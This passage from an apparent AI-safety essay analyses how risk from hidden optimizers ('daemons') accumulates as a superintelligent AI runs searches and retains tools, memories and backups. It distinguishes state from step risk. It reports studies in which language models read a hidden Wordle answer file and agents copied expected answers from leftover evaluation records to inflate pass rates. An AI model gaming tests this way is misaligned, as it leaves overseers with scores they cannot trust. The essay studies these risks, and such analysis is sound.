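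A superintelligence that designs all its own checks is likely to repeat the same mistakes in many of them. Checks by people, or by an AI that somebody else built, would probably miss different things, so they could be worth having even if they are much weaker.

Recovery also requires a clean version to return to. If a daemon stays quiet for a year and the AI keeps backups for only six months, every backup contains the daemon. Keeping one very old and carefully checked version would solve this, but the AI would have to relearn or recheck everything it had added since.

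### Keeping more of what a search finds

Suppose an AI installs 100 new tools a day and never removes any. After ten years it has 365,000 tools, with a combined exposure of about 670 million tool-days in use. If it instead removes each tool after 30 days, it never has more than 3,000, and the combined exposure is about 11 million tool-days. Exposure grows with the square of time in the first case but only in proportion to time in the second. A dormant daemon needs just one good opportunity, so the difference could matter a great deal even if the AI runs the same searches in both cases.

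Retention also makes searches less independent, because later searches start from what earlier ones produced. Consider 1,000 searches, each with a 0.1% chance of producing a daemon. If they are independent, the chance of at least one daemon is 63%. If they all depend on one shared library and fail only when it fails, the chance of any daemon is 0.1%, but all 1,000 searches would then produce one. The expected number of daemons is 1 in both cases. However, an AI that could easily survive one daemon at a time might be helpless if everything it had built failed at once.

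Some evidence suggests that retained experience makes bad behavior persist. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a hidden file that contained the answer. Three of the five models opened the file at least occasionally. They often needed several games to discover it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The models remembered all their earlier games, so the results can't separate the effect of knowing where the file was from any change in willingness to cheat. In Vaid's experiments on teams, most of the effect of seeing a cheat disappeared when a fresh agent received only notes. Removing memories may therefore reduce the risk nearly as much as removing tools.

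Records left over from earlier evaluations can be enough to make later ones unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents in a self-improvement loop that found such records in their workspaces, read the expected answers and copied them word for word. In another case, a change with no real content raised a measured pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. A system that keeps whatever raises its score would have kept that change and built on it.

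### What could make the risk fall

Retention can also reduce the risk, because once an AI has proved a scheduling program correct or examined it thoroughly, it can reuse that program instead of searching for another. Over time, it should accumulate checked solutions and need new searches for less of its work. It might eventually need only a small set of trusted planners that it understands completely.

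The AI should also search more wisely over time, because it can learn which methods tend to produce optimizers and replace some of its searches with deliberate design. This advantage should keep growing as long as its understanding improves at least as fast as its searches become more powerful. But it can't expect to foresee everything. *Survival Strategies* (2008) argues that relying on intelligence to survive becomes problematic when an agent can modify itself, and relates the difficulty to the halting problem. The halting problem rules out a general method for predicting the result of every possible change, but the AI could still restrict itself to changes it can analyze.

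An AI may also run out of unsolved problems. *What is existential security?* discusses Ord's reasons for thinking that humanity's risk could decline. It suggests that the number of new dangers may be limited, that technology may have a ceiling, and that earlier safety work continues to protect later generations. These reasons could also apply to an AI. After it has designed its power stations, medicines and factories, it may have few problems left that require a powerful search.

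But the problems that remain will probably be the hardest, and people may also keep giving the superintelligence more ambitious tasks. Roth and colleagues tested models at five levels of difficulty in three games, and cheating generally increased with difficulty. A superintelligence with sound goals would not aim to cheat, but hard problems could still be more dangerous because they need stronger searches and their answers are harder to check.

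Whether the risk grows depends on how fast the chance per search falls compared with how fast the number of searches grows. Suppose the risk in the first year is 0.1% and the AI runs ten times as many searches each year. If the chance per search falls by a factor of 20 each year, the annual risk halves and the total never exceeds 0.2%. If it falls by a factor of only 5, the annual risk doubles and the total reaches about 64% after ten years. Individual searches become safer in both cases, so evidence of that doesn't show that the annual risk is falling.

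### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in a certain situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. An asteroid impact is an example, since the chance of being hit by 2030 is higher than by 2029. A step risk comes from a transition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

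Runtime daemons fit partly into both categories. Each search is a small step, but when an AI runs similar searches all day, the risk accumulates like a state risk. Tools that stay installed are an ordinary state risk, because each day gives a dormant daemon another chance to act. Starting to use a new search method or suddenly getting a thousand times more computing power is a larger step. The danger may be concentrated in the first few searches, before the AI has learned how the new method fails.

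The two kinds of risk call for different precautions. An AI can reduce a state risk by ending the situation sooner, for instance by removing old tools or finishing a research program quickly. Hurrying is a poor response to a step risk if it leaves less time to prepare. Reducing one kind of risk can also increase the other. Suppose an AI's old tools carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and searching for proven tools to replace them all carries a one-time risk of 0.5%. If the new tools would be completely safe and waiting wouldn't make the search safer, replacing the old ones is worthwhile only if the AI expects to keep working for more than about five years.
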